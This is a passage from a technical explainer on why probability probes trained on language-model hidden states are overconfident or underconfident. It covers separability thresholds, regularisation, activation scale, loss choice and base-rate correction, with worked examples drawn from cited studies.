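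In the log loss, a positive case with score s adds ln(1 + e^(−s)), which shrinks as s rises, and a negative case adds ln(1 + e^s), which shrinks as s falls. If every training case is on the correct side of 0, doubling the weights and the offset doubles every score and makes every term smaller. Repeated doubling brings the loss closer to 0, but no finite weights make it exactly 0.

Suppose a hidden state is a single number, the negative training cases are at −2 and −1, the positive ones are at 1 and 2, and the probe has no offset. With a weight of 1, the average training loss is 0.22. With a weight of 5 it is 0.003, and with a weight of 10 it is 0.00002. For a new case at 0.3, the three probes output 0.57, 0.82 and 0.95. The probe that outputs 0.95 has the lowest training loss, although no training case is near 0.3.

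Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how the weights grow under gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After t steps on separable data, the weights are

w(t) = m × ln t + r(t)

where m points in the max-margin direction, the one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training cases. The remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of the weights therefore settles down while their length keeps increasing, but slowly. Once the logarithm dominates, doubling the length takes the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of a thousand. In practice, then, the slope of such a probe depends on when training stops.

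Validation loss, the loss on labelled cases outside the training set, reveals the problem. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the max-margin direction puts even one validation case on the wrong side, this loss eventually rises in proportion to ln t, while the classification error can keep falling. They trained an image network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and the length of the last layer's weights doubled. They advise using the error rather than the loss to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for yes-or-no decisions, but the rising loss matters to anyone who needs probabilities.

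The error doesn't always keep falling, however. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) considers noisy labels, where even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, with at least as many dimensions as training cases. It proves that as gradient descent converges, the log loss on new data grows without limit and the calibration error stays above a positive constant, which is smaller when the labels are more predictable. The paper defines calibration error as the mean squared difference between each output and that case's true probability, which is a stricter measure than ECE. But the ECE can't approach 0 either, because for outputs of 0 and 1 it equals the error rate, which noisy labels keep above 0.

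Long training can also worsen the direction of the weights. For one class of noisy problems, Wu and colleagues show that a classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many cases to get close to the lowest possible error, whereas gradient descent stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many. In their simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 cases, loss and error on new data both rose late in training. Label noise probably explains much of the contrast with the CIFAR10 experiment, where the photographs' labels are mostly unambiguous.

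Longer weights improve calibration when the label is as easy to detect as the errors that Phan and colleagues injected. They trained on at most 2,000 runs, fewer than the number of dimensions in any of their four models, so their training sets were almost certainly separable at every layer. The weights therefore had no finite optimum, and the duration of training determined their length. This fits the earlier inference that probes in the lower layers were underconfident.

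### How many labels it takes

It takes more labels than one might expect for the classes to overlap. In the 1960s Cover studied labels unrelated to the data, such as coin flips. He found that as the number of dimensions d and the number of cases n grow together, the cases are almost always separable if d/n is above 1/2 and almost never if it is below.

Many models have hidden states of about 4,000 dimensions. The three models in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, have 4,096, 4,096 and 2,880. For 4,096 dimensions, Cover's threshold is 8,192 cases, and the chance of perfect separation drops sharply around it. If the labels are coin flips and the cases are in general position (no special coincidences, such as too many of them on one plane), Cover's exact count shows that the chance that a probe with an offset can separate n cases in d dimensions equals the chance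 of at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For d = 4,096, the probe can therefore fit every label about 98% of the time with 8,000 cases, 50% with 8,192 and 1% with 8,400.

Candès and Sur extended the result to labels that do depend on the data. They assume that the features follow a normal distribution and that the labels follow a logistic model. Let X be a standard normal variable, and let the label Y be 1 with probability sigmoid(β₀ + γ₀X) and −1 otherwise. The offset β₀ sets how unbalanced the classes are, and γ₀, the standard deviation of the part of the true score that varies with the features, measures the strength of the signal. With Z as a further, independent standard normal variable, the threshold for d/n is

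min over t₀, t₁ of E[ max(t₀Y + t₁YX − Z, 0)² ]

With balanced classes and no signal, this gives Cover's 1/2. Imbalance and signal both lower the threshold, and so raise the number of labels that a probe needs:

| Labels | Threshold for d/n | Cases needed with 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, 50% positive | 0.5 | 8,192 |
| No signal, 90% positive | 0.255 | about 16,000 |
| Signal strength 2, 50% positive | about 0.345 | about 12,000 |

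Candès and Sur give the first two thresholds, and the third follows from their formula. A signal strength of 2 is moderate, since a probe with the true weights would have an AUROC of only about 0.86. As the signal gets stronger, the threshold falls towards 0, and in the limit of infinite strength no number of labels prevents separation. Simulations with 4,000 cases agree closely with the theory. With 90% positives and no signal, the data were never separable when d/n was below 0.24 and always separable when it was above 0.28.

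Many probing experiments fall short of these numbers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared types of probe using 600 training cases per domain, and in 599 or more dimensions a hyperplane can separate 600 points in general position however they are labelled. Xi and colleagues trained on about 10,000 answers, but the hidden states of Qwen3-14B have 5,120 dimensions, so d/n was still about 0.51, and the classes were unbalanced. Without regularisation, their Qwen probes would probably have had no finite solution at any layer. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *RAPTOR* that labelled hidden states are often nearly separable in practice, so they penalise large weights.

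A more flexible probe tends to be worse calibrated. With those 600 training cases, small neural networks with one or two hidden layers had substantially higher calibration errors than linear probes in every domain. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* attributes this to overfitting. But *On Calibration of Large Language Models* found no difference in performance between two-layer networks and linear probes.

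### Overconfidence when the classes overlap

Above the threshold the weights are finite, but Bai and colleagues prove that the probabilities are still not right on average, even when logistic regression is exactly the right model. Their theorem assumes the idealised case described earlier, with standard normal inputs and labels that follow a logistic model with true weights w*. It also assumes that training minimises the log loss without regularisation, and that the number of cases n and the number of dimensions d grow together, with d/n approaching a small constant.

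Under these assumptions, the classifier is overconfident at every output. For an output p above 0.5, the true share of positives is lower than p. When d/n is small, this difference is proportional to d/n. The average calibration error is also proportional to d/n.

Classical results differ because they keep the number of predictors, d, fixed while the number of labeled examples, n, grows. In that limit, the calibration error at a given output is about equally likely to be positive or negative, and it shrinks like 1/√n. The limit is a better approximation for a model with five predictors than for a probe with 4,096.

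Bai and colleagues also give an expression for the size of the error. Applied to logistic regression, it says that for small d/n the calibration error at output p is d/n times

p(1 − p) × logit(p) × (a + v / ‖w*‖²) + ½ × p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × v

Here a measures how much training stretches the weights along the true direction, and v measures how much random weight it adds in all the other directions. Both are positive, so both terms increase overconfidence when p is above 0.5. For ‖w*‖ = 1, a is about 1.05 and v about 4.8, and the error at an output of 0.9 is about 1.3 × d/n. With 20 cases per dimension, an output of 0.9 is too high by about 0.07. With 100 cases per dimension, the error falls to 0.013, but reaching that ratio for a hidden state of 4,096 dimensions would require about 410,000 labels.

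The strength of the signal also matters. At an output of 0.9, the same expression gives about 3.7 × d/n for ‖w*‖ = 0.5 and about 0.8 × d/n for ‖w*‖ = 2. In a layer sweep, d and n are usually the same at every layer while the signal varies, so an unregularised probe should be more overconfident at a given output when the layer's signal is weaker. Calibration and separability would then improve together. The threshold of Candès and Sur has the opposite effect, because a stronger signal makes separation more likely. With 10,000 labels and 4,096 dimensions, the weights may be finite at an uninformative layer and diverge at an informative one.

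Simulations by Bai and colleagues with 100 dimensions and d/n between 0.01 and 0.25 match their theory almost exactly, so the result doesn't require enormous datasets. The result depends on the sigmoid, which flattens as the score rises above 0. Bai and colleagues constructed a different curve that makes the classifier underconfident, but only for outputs between 0.5 and 0.51.

### What an output of 0.9 means

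The theorem rests on the closed form introduced earlier. For learned weights ŵ at an angle θ to w*, it gives a calibration error of

error at p = p − E[ sigmoid( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) × cos θ × logit(p) + sin θ × ‖w*‖ × Z ) ]

If the probe outputs a probability p, the learned score ŵ·x equals logit(p), so the input's component along ŵ is logit(p) / ‖ŵ‖. The output contains no information about the input's components perpendicular to ŵ.

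The true score w*·x is the sum of two terms. The component of the true weight vector along the learned direction contributes ‖w*‖ × cos θ × logit(p) / ‖ŵ‖. The component at a right angle to the learned direction contributes ‖w*‖ × sin θ × Z, where Z is the input along that component and is still a standard normal variable. This second term therefore varies randomly with a standard deviation of ‖w*‖ × sin θ. Averaging the sigmoid of the true score over Z gives the true share of positives.

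In this model, AUROC depends on the angle θ and the true signal ‖w*‖, while calibration also depends on ‖ŵ‖.

Suppose ‖w*‖ = 2, cos θ = 0.8 and ‖ŵ‖ = 4. The learned weights are about 37 degrees off and twice as long as the true ones. For an output of 0.9, the calculation is:

- logit(0.9) is 2.197.
- The factor in front of it is (2 / 4) × 0.8 = 0.4, so the average true score is 0.88.
- sin θ is 0.6, so the true score varies around 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
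- The average of sigmoid(0.88 + 1.2 × Z) is about 0.67.

Only about 67% of the cases with an output of 0.9 are positive. Most of the error comes from the slope, which alone lowers the probability to sigmoid(0.88) ≈ 0.71. Random variation accounts for the rest because the sigmoid is curved, so a drop in the true score lowers the probability more than an equal rise increases it.

A single multiplier repairs nearly all of this. Multiplying the probe's scores by 0.32 is equivalent to shortening ŵ from 4 to 1.28, and it brings the outputs close to the true shares over the whole range:

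| Original output | True share of positives | Output after multiplying the score by 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The ECE falls from about 0.16 to less than 0.01. The AUROC stays at 0.78, compared with 0.86 for a probe with the true weights. The correct length for this probe is 1.28, below the true length of 2.

The same formula covers separable data, where ‖ŵ‖ grows without limit. The first term inside the sigmoid then goes to zero, and the average approaches 0.5 for every p strictly between 0 and 1. In that limit, an output of 0.75 comes only from cases extremely close to the boundary, and half of those are positive.

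In practice, w* and θ are unknown. Gao and colleagues suggest an approximation using two probes trained on independent samples: the cosine similarity of their directions, which can be measured, is roughly cos²θ, or 0.64 in the example. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove that for normally distributed inputs one can estimate θ consistently and use it to calibrate the classifier, and that Platt scaling converges to the same solution under certain conditions.

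### Errors that an average correction leaves

A probe can be calibrated on average and still give the wrong probability for most individual cases. In the example, the cases with an original output of 0.9 have true scores with a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 1.2. About one in six therefore has a true probability below 0.42, and about one in six has a true probability above 0.89. The corrected probe assigns 0.67 to all of them, which is their average true probability. Changing the slope or offset cannot separate these cases, because the probe gives them all the same score.

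*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) compares three probabilities for each new case: the output of logistic regression, the true probability, and the best estimate possible from the same training data. The inputs are normally distributed, and the labels follow a probit curve, which closely resembles the sigmoid. The best estimate averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors, each weighted by how plausible it is given the training data. These Bayesian estimates are perfectly calibrated.

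In one setting, Clarté and colleagues used 10 training cases per dimension and no regularisation. Logistic regression was overconfident, as Bai and colleagues had found. Among cases with the same output, the true probabilities had the same average as the best estimates but were much more spread out. Clarté and colleagues conclude that calibration is "only a very partial fix" for the probabilities of logistic regression.

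The comparison also indicates that, in this setting, most of the error remaining after recalibration is due to the shortage of labels, and a better training method could remove only a small part of it. The best estimates varied little among cases with the same output, so logistic regression had already extracted most of the information about each case in the training data. The error rates are consistent with this, at 17.4% for logistic regression, 17.3% for the best estimate and 14.8% for a classifier that uses the true weights.

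Someone estimating how many of 1,000 flagged answers are wrong needs only the average probability to be right, but the spread of individual errors makes decisions about single answers less reliable. This spread appears as lower resolution in the Brier score. A probe at a different layer could reduce it if that probe's direction is at a smaller angle to the true direction.

### How far real hidden states depart from the assumptions

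The inputs in these theorems are normally distributed, and the theorem of Bai and colleagues also requires them to be uncorrelated. Real hidden states satisfy neither condition.

Correlation between inputs is the less serious problem. The separability threshold of Candès and Sur holds for any nonsingular covariance matrix, and the results of Wu and colleagues allow inputs to vary much more in some directions than in others. The closed form also still holds for correlated inputs if ‖ŵ‖ is read as the standard deviation of the probe's scores, ‖w*‖ as the standard deviation of the true scores, and cos θ as the correlation between the two. With these readings, the formula holds if the two scores follow a joint normal distribution centred on 0, even if the whole hidden state does not.

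That condition is more plausible, because a weighted sum of many numbers is often roughly normal even if the numbers themselves are not. But it fails for labels that are easy to detect. When a probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores usually form two peaks, one for each class, so the closed form doesn't apply.

Correlation between the dimensions of the hidden states affects how quickly training finds a separating hyperplane. If the hidden states vary mostly along a few hundred directions, the probe may need the thousands of other directions, where the states barely vary, to separate noisy labels. Gradient descent changes the weights slowly along those directions, so a short training run may stop long before the weights become extreme. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance, as Gao and colleagues do, removes some of this protection.

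Other results do not assume normally distributed inputs. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the separability threshold to other models for binary labels and to elliptical distributions, which include the normal distribution and some with heavier tails. Bai and colleagues tested their conclusion on 25,000 CIFAR10 photographs from five classes, with 3,072 pixel values per photograph. Logistic regression was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model. The pixel values are certainly not normally distributed, but the test did not include hidden states.

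The assumption that the labels follow a logistic model is harder to justify, because the log-odds of a correct answer may not be a weighted sum of activations. Clarté and colleagues tested a mild violation by fitting logistic regression to labels generated by a probit model. As the number of labels grew, the calibration error at an output of 0.75 levelled off at about 0.001 rather than falling to 0. This error is harmless, but the logistic and probit curves are nearly identical, and a worse mismatch could leave a larger error.

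The ratio d/n understates the problem when cases are not independent. If a researcher takes 20 tokens from each of 500 texts, the dataset has 10,000 rows but contains much less information than 10,000 independent cases would.

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models. For each combination of two models, three datasets and two layers, they varied the number of training cases (n) while keeping the dimension (d) fixed, and compared the accuracy of their probes with a predictor based on the theory. The median correlation over the 12 combinations was 0.90, but they report the best result over a range of penalties, which inflates the apparent fit. They conclude that n/d determines much of the change in accuracy even though real hidden states are correlated and not normally distributed.

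They also measured how stable the learned directions are by repeatedly dropping a random 20% of the training cases and retraining the probes. With a fixed, untuned penalty, the median similarity between the directions was 0.81, averaged over layers. These probes shared most of their training data, so independent samples would probably have given less similar directions. An angle of 37 degrees to the true direction, as in the worked example, is therefore plausible.

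The closed form predicts calibration as well as accuracy and direction, but Gao and colleagues did not test its calibration prediction. The theory gives good reason to expect an unregularised probe to be overconfident when the label is noisy and there are few cases per dimension. It predicts the exact size of the error at a particular layer less reliably, so one has to measure that on held-out labels.

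## How regularisation, activation size and the training loss change calibration

Much of the overconfidence of a probe trained on few labels comes from a weight vector that is too long, so most researchers shorten it by penalising large weights or stopping training early. Neither method is designed to produce the length that gives correct probabilities, so the vector can end up too long or too short. The result also depends on the size of the hidden states, so the same training recipe can produce an overconfident probe at one layer and an underconfident one at another.

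### What a penalty does to the outputs

The usual penalty, known as L2, adds the squared length of the weights to the average log loss:

penalised loss = log loss + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which usually leaves the offset b alone. Even on separable data this loss has a minimum, because at some point longer weights cost more than they save. At the minimum, the weights satisfy

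λw = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

λ‖w‖² = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(w·hᵢ)

The left side is positive, so in the training data labels exceed outputs more where scores are high than where they are low, and a steeper slope would fit those data better. In this sense, every L2-penalised probe is underconfident on its own training cases. Overfitting tends to make the probe overconfident on new cases, because the learned weights partly reflect chance patterns in the training set. Which effect is larger depends on λ.

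In the earlier example of a weight vector 37 degrees off the true direction, shortening the vector from length 4 to 1.28 lowered an output of 0.9 to the correct 0.67. A penalty that shortened it further, to 0.5, would lower the output to 0.57 and make the probe underconfident. A real penalty also changes the vector's direction, because it shrinks the weights most along directions in which the hidden states barely vary. This can change AUROC somewhat too.

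Clarté and colleagues found this shift from overconfidence to underconfidence in their idealised model. They also compared choosing λ by the lowest classification error on validation data with choosing it by the lowest log loss. The two methods gave nearly the same test error and test loss. At an output of 0.75, however, choosing by log loss usually left the classifier much less overconfident, and made it slightly underconfident when there were few cases per dimension. With many cases and noisy labels, choosing by log loss left the classifier more overconfident than choosing by classification error did. Better average calibration also did not mean better estimates for individual cases. Among cases with an output of 0.75, the best possible estimates varied more when λ was chosen by log loss.

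### One penalty at two layers

Suppose two layers contain the same information, but every activation at the second layer is ten times larger. A probe at the second layer then needs weights only a tenth as large to produce the same scores. If the weights at the first layer have a length of 2, their penalty is (λ/2) × 2² = 2λ. At the second layer the length is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.02λ, a hundredth as much. In general, multiplying the hidden states by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c². The same λ therefore penalises the probe with larger activations less, and that probe gives more extreme outputs.

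Training for a fixed number of steps has a similar effect. If the hidden states are ten times larger, plain gradient descent changes the weights ten times as much at each step, and each change in the weights moves the score ten times as far, so the scores initially grow a hundred times as fast. With Adam, a common variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, the factor is closer to ten.

A toy example shows the size of the effect. The hidden state is a single number, a for every positive case and −a for every negative one, with equally many of each and no offset. The table's second column gives the output for positive cases after training to the minimum with λ = 0.1. The third column gives it after 1,000 steps of gradient descent with no penalty and a learning rate (the multiplier for each step) of 0.01.

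| Activation size a | Output for positives, with penalty | Output for positives, after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

The AUROC is 1 in every row, but the ECE falls from 0.49 in the first row to less than 0.01 in the last. With a noisy label, larger activations could make the weight vector too long, and so make the probe overconfident.

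The two columns are similar because stopping training after a fixed number of steps acts roughly like a penalty with λ = 1 / (learning rate × steps), which is also 0.1 here. Sarfati and colleagues instead used validation loss to decide when to stop, which approximately adapts the number of steps to each layer.

### Could activation size explain the layer curves?

Each layer of a language model adds its output to the residual stream, so hidden states should grow with depth unless the additions cancel. If 36 layers each added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the last hidden state would be six times as long as the first, and a fixed λ would penalise the same scores 1/36 as much. Real networks may not follow this pattern. Total length is also only a rough guide, because the slope depends on how much the hidden states vary between cases, and a large component that all cases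 share acts like an offset.

Growth in activation size across layers could explain why Phan and colleagues, who trained their probes with the same recipe at every layer, found high ECEs in the lower layers, as in the toy table. But if size were the only cause, the last layer should have the lowest ECE for such an easy label, and in three of their four models the chosen layer is only a little past the middle. Activation size is therefore a plausible partial explanation. Dividing each layer's hidden states by their typical variation and retraining the probes would test it directly.

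Researchers often go further and standardise the features by subtracting each dimension's training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* did this at every eighth layer of five language models, then reduced the result to 128 directions and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Raw activation size therefore cannot explain the differences that remain between these probes. The table shows two sets of results for Qwen3-14B, from hidden states after the answer.

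| Layer | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, logic questions | ECE, logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

On factual questions, layers 16 and 32 rank answers about equally well, but the ECE is nearly twice as high at layer 32. On logic questions, layer 32 has both the best ranking and the worst calibration. Other models show different patterns. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the last layer is worst on both measures for factual questions. Each test set had about 720 cases, so small differences may be noise, but the gap between ranking and calibration also appears with harder labels.

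These probes were probably overconfident. They had about 970 training cases for 128 directions, or 0.13 directions per case. At that ratio, for a label that the best probe could predict with an AUROC of about 0.74, Bai and colleagues' formula implies that an output of 0.9 from a probe trained without a penalty is roughly 0.17 too high. The default penalty was probably too weak to remove all of this error.

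Standardising gives every layer's activations the same overall size, but layers still differ in how strong the signal is and in how the variation is spread over directions. Both differences affect the best λ, so a researcher has to choose λ separately for each layer.

### Eight image models under one recipe

The most extensive evidence on how a penalty affects ranking and calibration comes from medical images. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) compared eight frozen image models on tiles, small squares cut from microscope images of tissue. Seven of the models were trained on pathology images and the eighth, CLIP, on general ones. Koyun trained linear probes for each model on six datasets, using six label budgets from 1% to 100% of the available labels and three random seeds. Koyun then averaged the resulting 864 probes over seeds, which left 288 cells, one for each combination of model, dataset and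 label budget.

All probes used L2-penalised logistic regression from the software library scikit-learn, with C set to 1. A larger C means a weaker penalty. C multiplies the sum of the losses, not their average, so in the notation used here λ = 1 / (C × n). With C fixed, the penalty was far stronger when labels were scarce, and λ ranged from 0.14 for the smallest training set (7 tiles) to 0.000004 for the largest (262,144 tiles).

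Koyun also scaled every embedding, the vector a model produces for a tile, to a length of 1. A vector of 1,024 standardised features typically has a length of 32. By the rule for activation size, C = 1 is about 1,000 times as strict on these embeddings as on standardised features, so the same value of C can be a heavy penalty in one experiment and negligible in another.

Such a strict penalty should cause underconfidence, and Koyun found it in 252 of the 288 cells. Koyun identified it by fitting a temperature, a number that divides the scores, on separate labelled tiles. A temperature below 1 means that the scores were too small. It was below 1 in 189 of the 192 cells with more than two classes, but in only 63 of the 96 with two. On SPIDER-Breast, which has 18 classes, the scores at 1% of labels needed to be 2.5 to 3.6 times larger. Overconfidence appeared mainly on PCam, the largest dataset,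 at 25% of labels and above, where λ was smallest. It also appeared on the small dataset MHIST at 1% and 5% of labels, where most probes put nearly every tile in one class.

To test how much the penalty mattered, Koyun retrained the probes on three of the datasets with C at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and compared the resulting rankings of the eight models with the ranking at C = 1. The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For rankings by AUROC, the mean τ was 0.82, so about 91% of the pairs of models kept their order. For rankings by ECE before any correction, it was 0.02, so only about 51% of the pairs did, close to the 50% expected by chance.

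The agreement between the two kinds of ranking changed as well. Across all six datasets, the rank correlation between AUROC and uncorrected ECE, where a positive value means that models with better ranking also have better calibration, was 0.47 with all labels and −0.46 with 1% of them. After temperature scaling the values were 0.52 and −0.24, although the second is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On the three datasets with several penalties, the correlations for uncorrected ECE were:

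| C | 1% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.41 | −0.46 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.54 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Underconfidence probably explains most of the negative values. If a probe's confidence is too low throughout, its ECE is its accuracy minus its average confidence. When a strong penalty keeps all eight probes at similarly low confidence, the most accurate probe has the highest ECE. On SPIDER-Breast with 1% of labels, three of the strongest models had ECEs between 0.42 and 0.47, while CLIP had 0.21. With all labels and the weakest penalty, this effect largely disappears, and the better models are also better calibrated.

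Some of the low ECEs came from nearly useless probes. On three datasets, with 1% of the labels, CLIP had the worst AUROC but the best ECE after temperature scaling. On one of them, its probe assigned 92% of the test tiles to a single class.

PRISM compares eight models, not the layers of one network. A ranking of layers by ECE may be just as sensitive to the penalty, because a layer sweep also applies one recipe to several frozen representations, but these results do not show that. The models also differ in more ways than the layers of one network do. Their embeddings have between 512 and 2,560 dimensions, and three models received images prepared differently from how their developers recommend, which Koyun acknowledges as a confounder.

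### Linear and non-linear probes

Koyun repeated the experiment using a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units as the probe. On average, its ECE was lower than the linear probe's by 0.128 with 1% of the labels and by 0.039 with all of them, while its AUROC was only 0.004 to 0.015 higher. Changing the probe had little effect on how the eight models ranked by AUROC (τ = 0.85) but considerably changed how they ranked by ECE (τ = 0.29).

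The 600-example comparison in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* suggests the opposite. Logistic regression had average ECEs between 0.10 and 0.28, depending on the subject and on whether the probe read the hidden state before or after the answer. Neural networks with one or two hidden layers had ECEs between 0.33 and 0.48. Calibration errors that large almost certainly reflect overconfidence. The study's linear probes mostly had AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.8. At such modest accuracy, outputs too close to 0.5 could not produce an ECE near 0.48, but outputs of only 0 and 1 could if nearly half of them were wrong.

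The two results are compatible if the linear probes were miscalibrated in opposite directions. A more flexible probe can fit the training labels more closely, which tends to make its outputs more extreme. In PRISM the linear probes were mostly underconfident, so more extreme outputs could improve calibration. In the language-model study the linear probes were probably overconfident already, and extra flexibility increased the overconfidence. Neither study tested this explanation, and the networks may also have differed in how strictly their training limited the weights.

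Results on LungHist700, a dataset of lung tissue with at most 483 training tiles, offer some support for it. As the number of labels rose from 7 to 483, the ECE of the linear probe for a model called UNI rose from 0.213 to 0.313. With the neural network, it fell from 0.144 to 0.086. More labels should improve accuracy, but the penalty holds down the linear probe's confidence, so it cannot rise to match. Koyun likewise attributes the rising ECE to the linear-probe protocol.

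Flexible probes can give good probabilities when they have enough data. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) predicted whether the reasoning of two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems would end in a correct answer. Their probe was a small transformer with over 15 million parameters. For each model they had 144,000 reasoning traces from about 36,000 problems, and they trained on roughly 70% of them with early stopping. On problems outside the training set, the AUROC was 0.814 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.809 for the 8-billion-parameter one, with ECEs of 0.014 and 0.024 before any correction. The probes thus combined moderate ranking with good probabilities, the reverse of a lower layer in the experiment of Phan and colleagues.

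### The choice of loss

Subhnil and colleagues trained their probe with log loss, then trained a variant with the Brier score. The variant's results were within the spread between random seeds on every measure of ranking and calibration. They did not compare the two versions pair by pair, so a small difference remains possible.

Theory gives a reason to expect similar results from log loss and the Brier score. Both are proper, and Subhnil and colleagues prove that the true probability of a correct answer given the hidden states minimises both. But the proof assumes unlimited data and a probe that can represent any function. A linear probe cannot, so the two losses can lead to different weights. Each training case pushes its own score in proportion to y − p under log loss and 2(y − p) × p(1 − p) under the Brier score. For a positive case with an output of 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.02. Cases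 that a linear probe gets badly wrong therefore have little effect on its training under the Brier score, which helps if those cases are mislabelled but otherwise hurts. On separable data, both losses approach 0 as the weights grow, so the Brier score does not prevent overconfidence.

Class weights have a more predictable effect. Researchers often give the rarer class more weight in the loss so that the probe doesn't neglect it. If positive cases count k times as much as negative ones, the best output for a case with a true probability q is no longer q but

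p = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

Suppose 20% of the cases are positive and k, the weight on each positive case, is 4, so that both classes have the same total weight. A case with a true probability of 0.2 then gets an output of 0.5. The weighting causes a pure offset error because it adds ln k, here about 1.4, to the ideal score of every case.

Label smoothing, another common change, replaces the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme targets, such as 0.025 and 0.975 for a smoothing of 0.05. With these targets, the best output is 0.95q + 0.025, where q is the true probability of label 1. Smoothing keeps the weights finite even on separable data, but it makes the probabilities slightly underconfident.

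Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, used both class weights and label smoothing. They trained five non-linear probes to detect answers by LLaMA-2-7B that the accompanying passage did not support. In cross-validation, which trains and tests each probe on five different splits of the data, the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE belonged to different probes. On a separate test set of 5,000 answers, one probe, a "hierarchical" transformer that first processes each layer and then combines them, was best on both:

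| Probe | AUROC, cross-validation | ECE, cross-validation | AUROC, test set | ECE, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transformer | 0.852 | 0.172 | 0.849 | 0.175 |
| Hierarchical transformer | 0.849 | 0.185 | 0.858 | 0.103 |
| Cross-layer attention | 0.828 | 0.123 | 0.829 | 0.114 |

These results are weak evidence that different kinds of probe give the best ranking and the best calibration, but better evidence that calibration is less stable than ranking. Retraining each of these three probes on a slightly different split of the data barely changed how well it ranked answers (the standard deviation of AUROC was below 0.01) but noticeably changed its probabilities (the standard deviation of ECE was between 0.05 and 0.08). Class weights may also explain part of the high ECEs. Salehmohamed and colleagues suggest correcting these with temperature scaling before the probes are used.

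### Why difference-in-means scores are not probabilities

Some probes involve no training loss at all. A difference-in-means probe averages the hidden states of the positive cases and those of the negative cases, and uses the difference between the two averages as its direction:

score = (μ₊ − μ₋)·h

This method is quick to compute and often ranks cases well, but it does not fit the scores to observed frequencies. The scores also depend on the scale of the hidden states. Making the hidden states ten times larger makes the scores a hundred times larger, because hidden states are used both to compute the direction and to represent the case being scored.

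In one special case the correct scale is known. Suppose the two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with the same variance σ² in every direction and no correlations. The log-odds of a positive label are then

(μ₊ − μ₋)·(h − m) / σ²

where m is the midpoint between the averages. The direction is right, but the score needs an offset and has to be divided by σ², which the difference between the averages does not reveal. If the averages are 2 apart and σ is 1, a case at the positive average has a centred score of 2, and the sigmoid gives the correct probability, 0.88. If all activations are ten times larger, the score is 200 and the output is practically 1. If they are ten times smaller, the score is 0.02 and the output is 0.505. The correct probability is 0.88 throughout. With correlated dimensions, the best direction itself differs from the difference in means.

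Logistic regression with a very strong penalty comes close to the same probe. With equally many positive and negative cases, every output is then near 0.5, and the condition for the minimum reduces to

w ≈ (μ₊ − μ₋) / (4λ)

The data determine the probe's direction, while the regularisation strength λ and the distance between the class averages determine its scale. The scores from a difference-in-means probe are not even nominally probabilities, so converting them to probabilities requires fitting a slope and an offset on labelled cases.

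## Why probabilities fail on new data while the ranking holds

A slope and an offset that give correct probabilities on one set of cases may give wrong ones on another. The ranking is often more robust, because shifting all scores by the same amount changes every probability but not the AUROC. A new base rate causes this kind of shift, and adding one constant to every score corrects it. A mixture of populations may need a different constant for each population. When the texts or images change, finding the right correction usually takes labels from the new source, and sometimes the ranking fails too.

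### A new base rate

Suppose positive cases look the same in the new data as in the training data, and so do negative ones, but positives have become rarer. Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of a positive label into two parts:

logit P(y = 1 | h) = ln [ P(h | y = 1) / P(h | y = 0) ] + logit(π)

Here π is the base rate. The first part compares how common the hidden state h is among positives and among negatives, and this comparison stays the same. Only the second part changes, so a move from base rate π to π′ requires the same correction for every case:

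new score = old score + logit(π′) − logit(π)

With balanced training classes, logit(π) is 0. If 5% of the new cases are positive, logit(π′) is ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94. An output of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 2.20. Adding −2.94 gives −0.75, or a probability of 0.32. Outputs of 0.5, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.05, 0.5 and 0.84.

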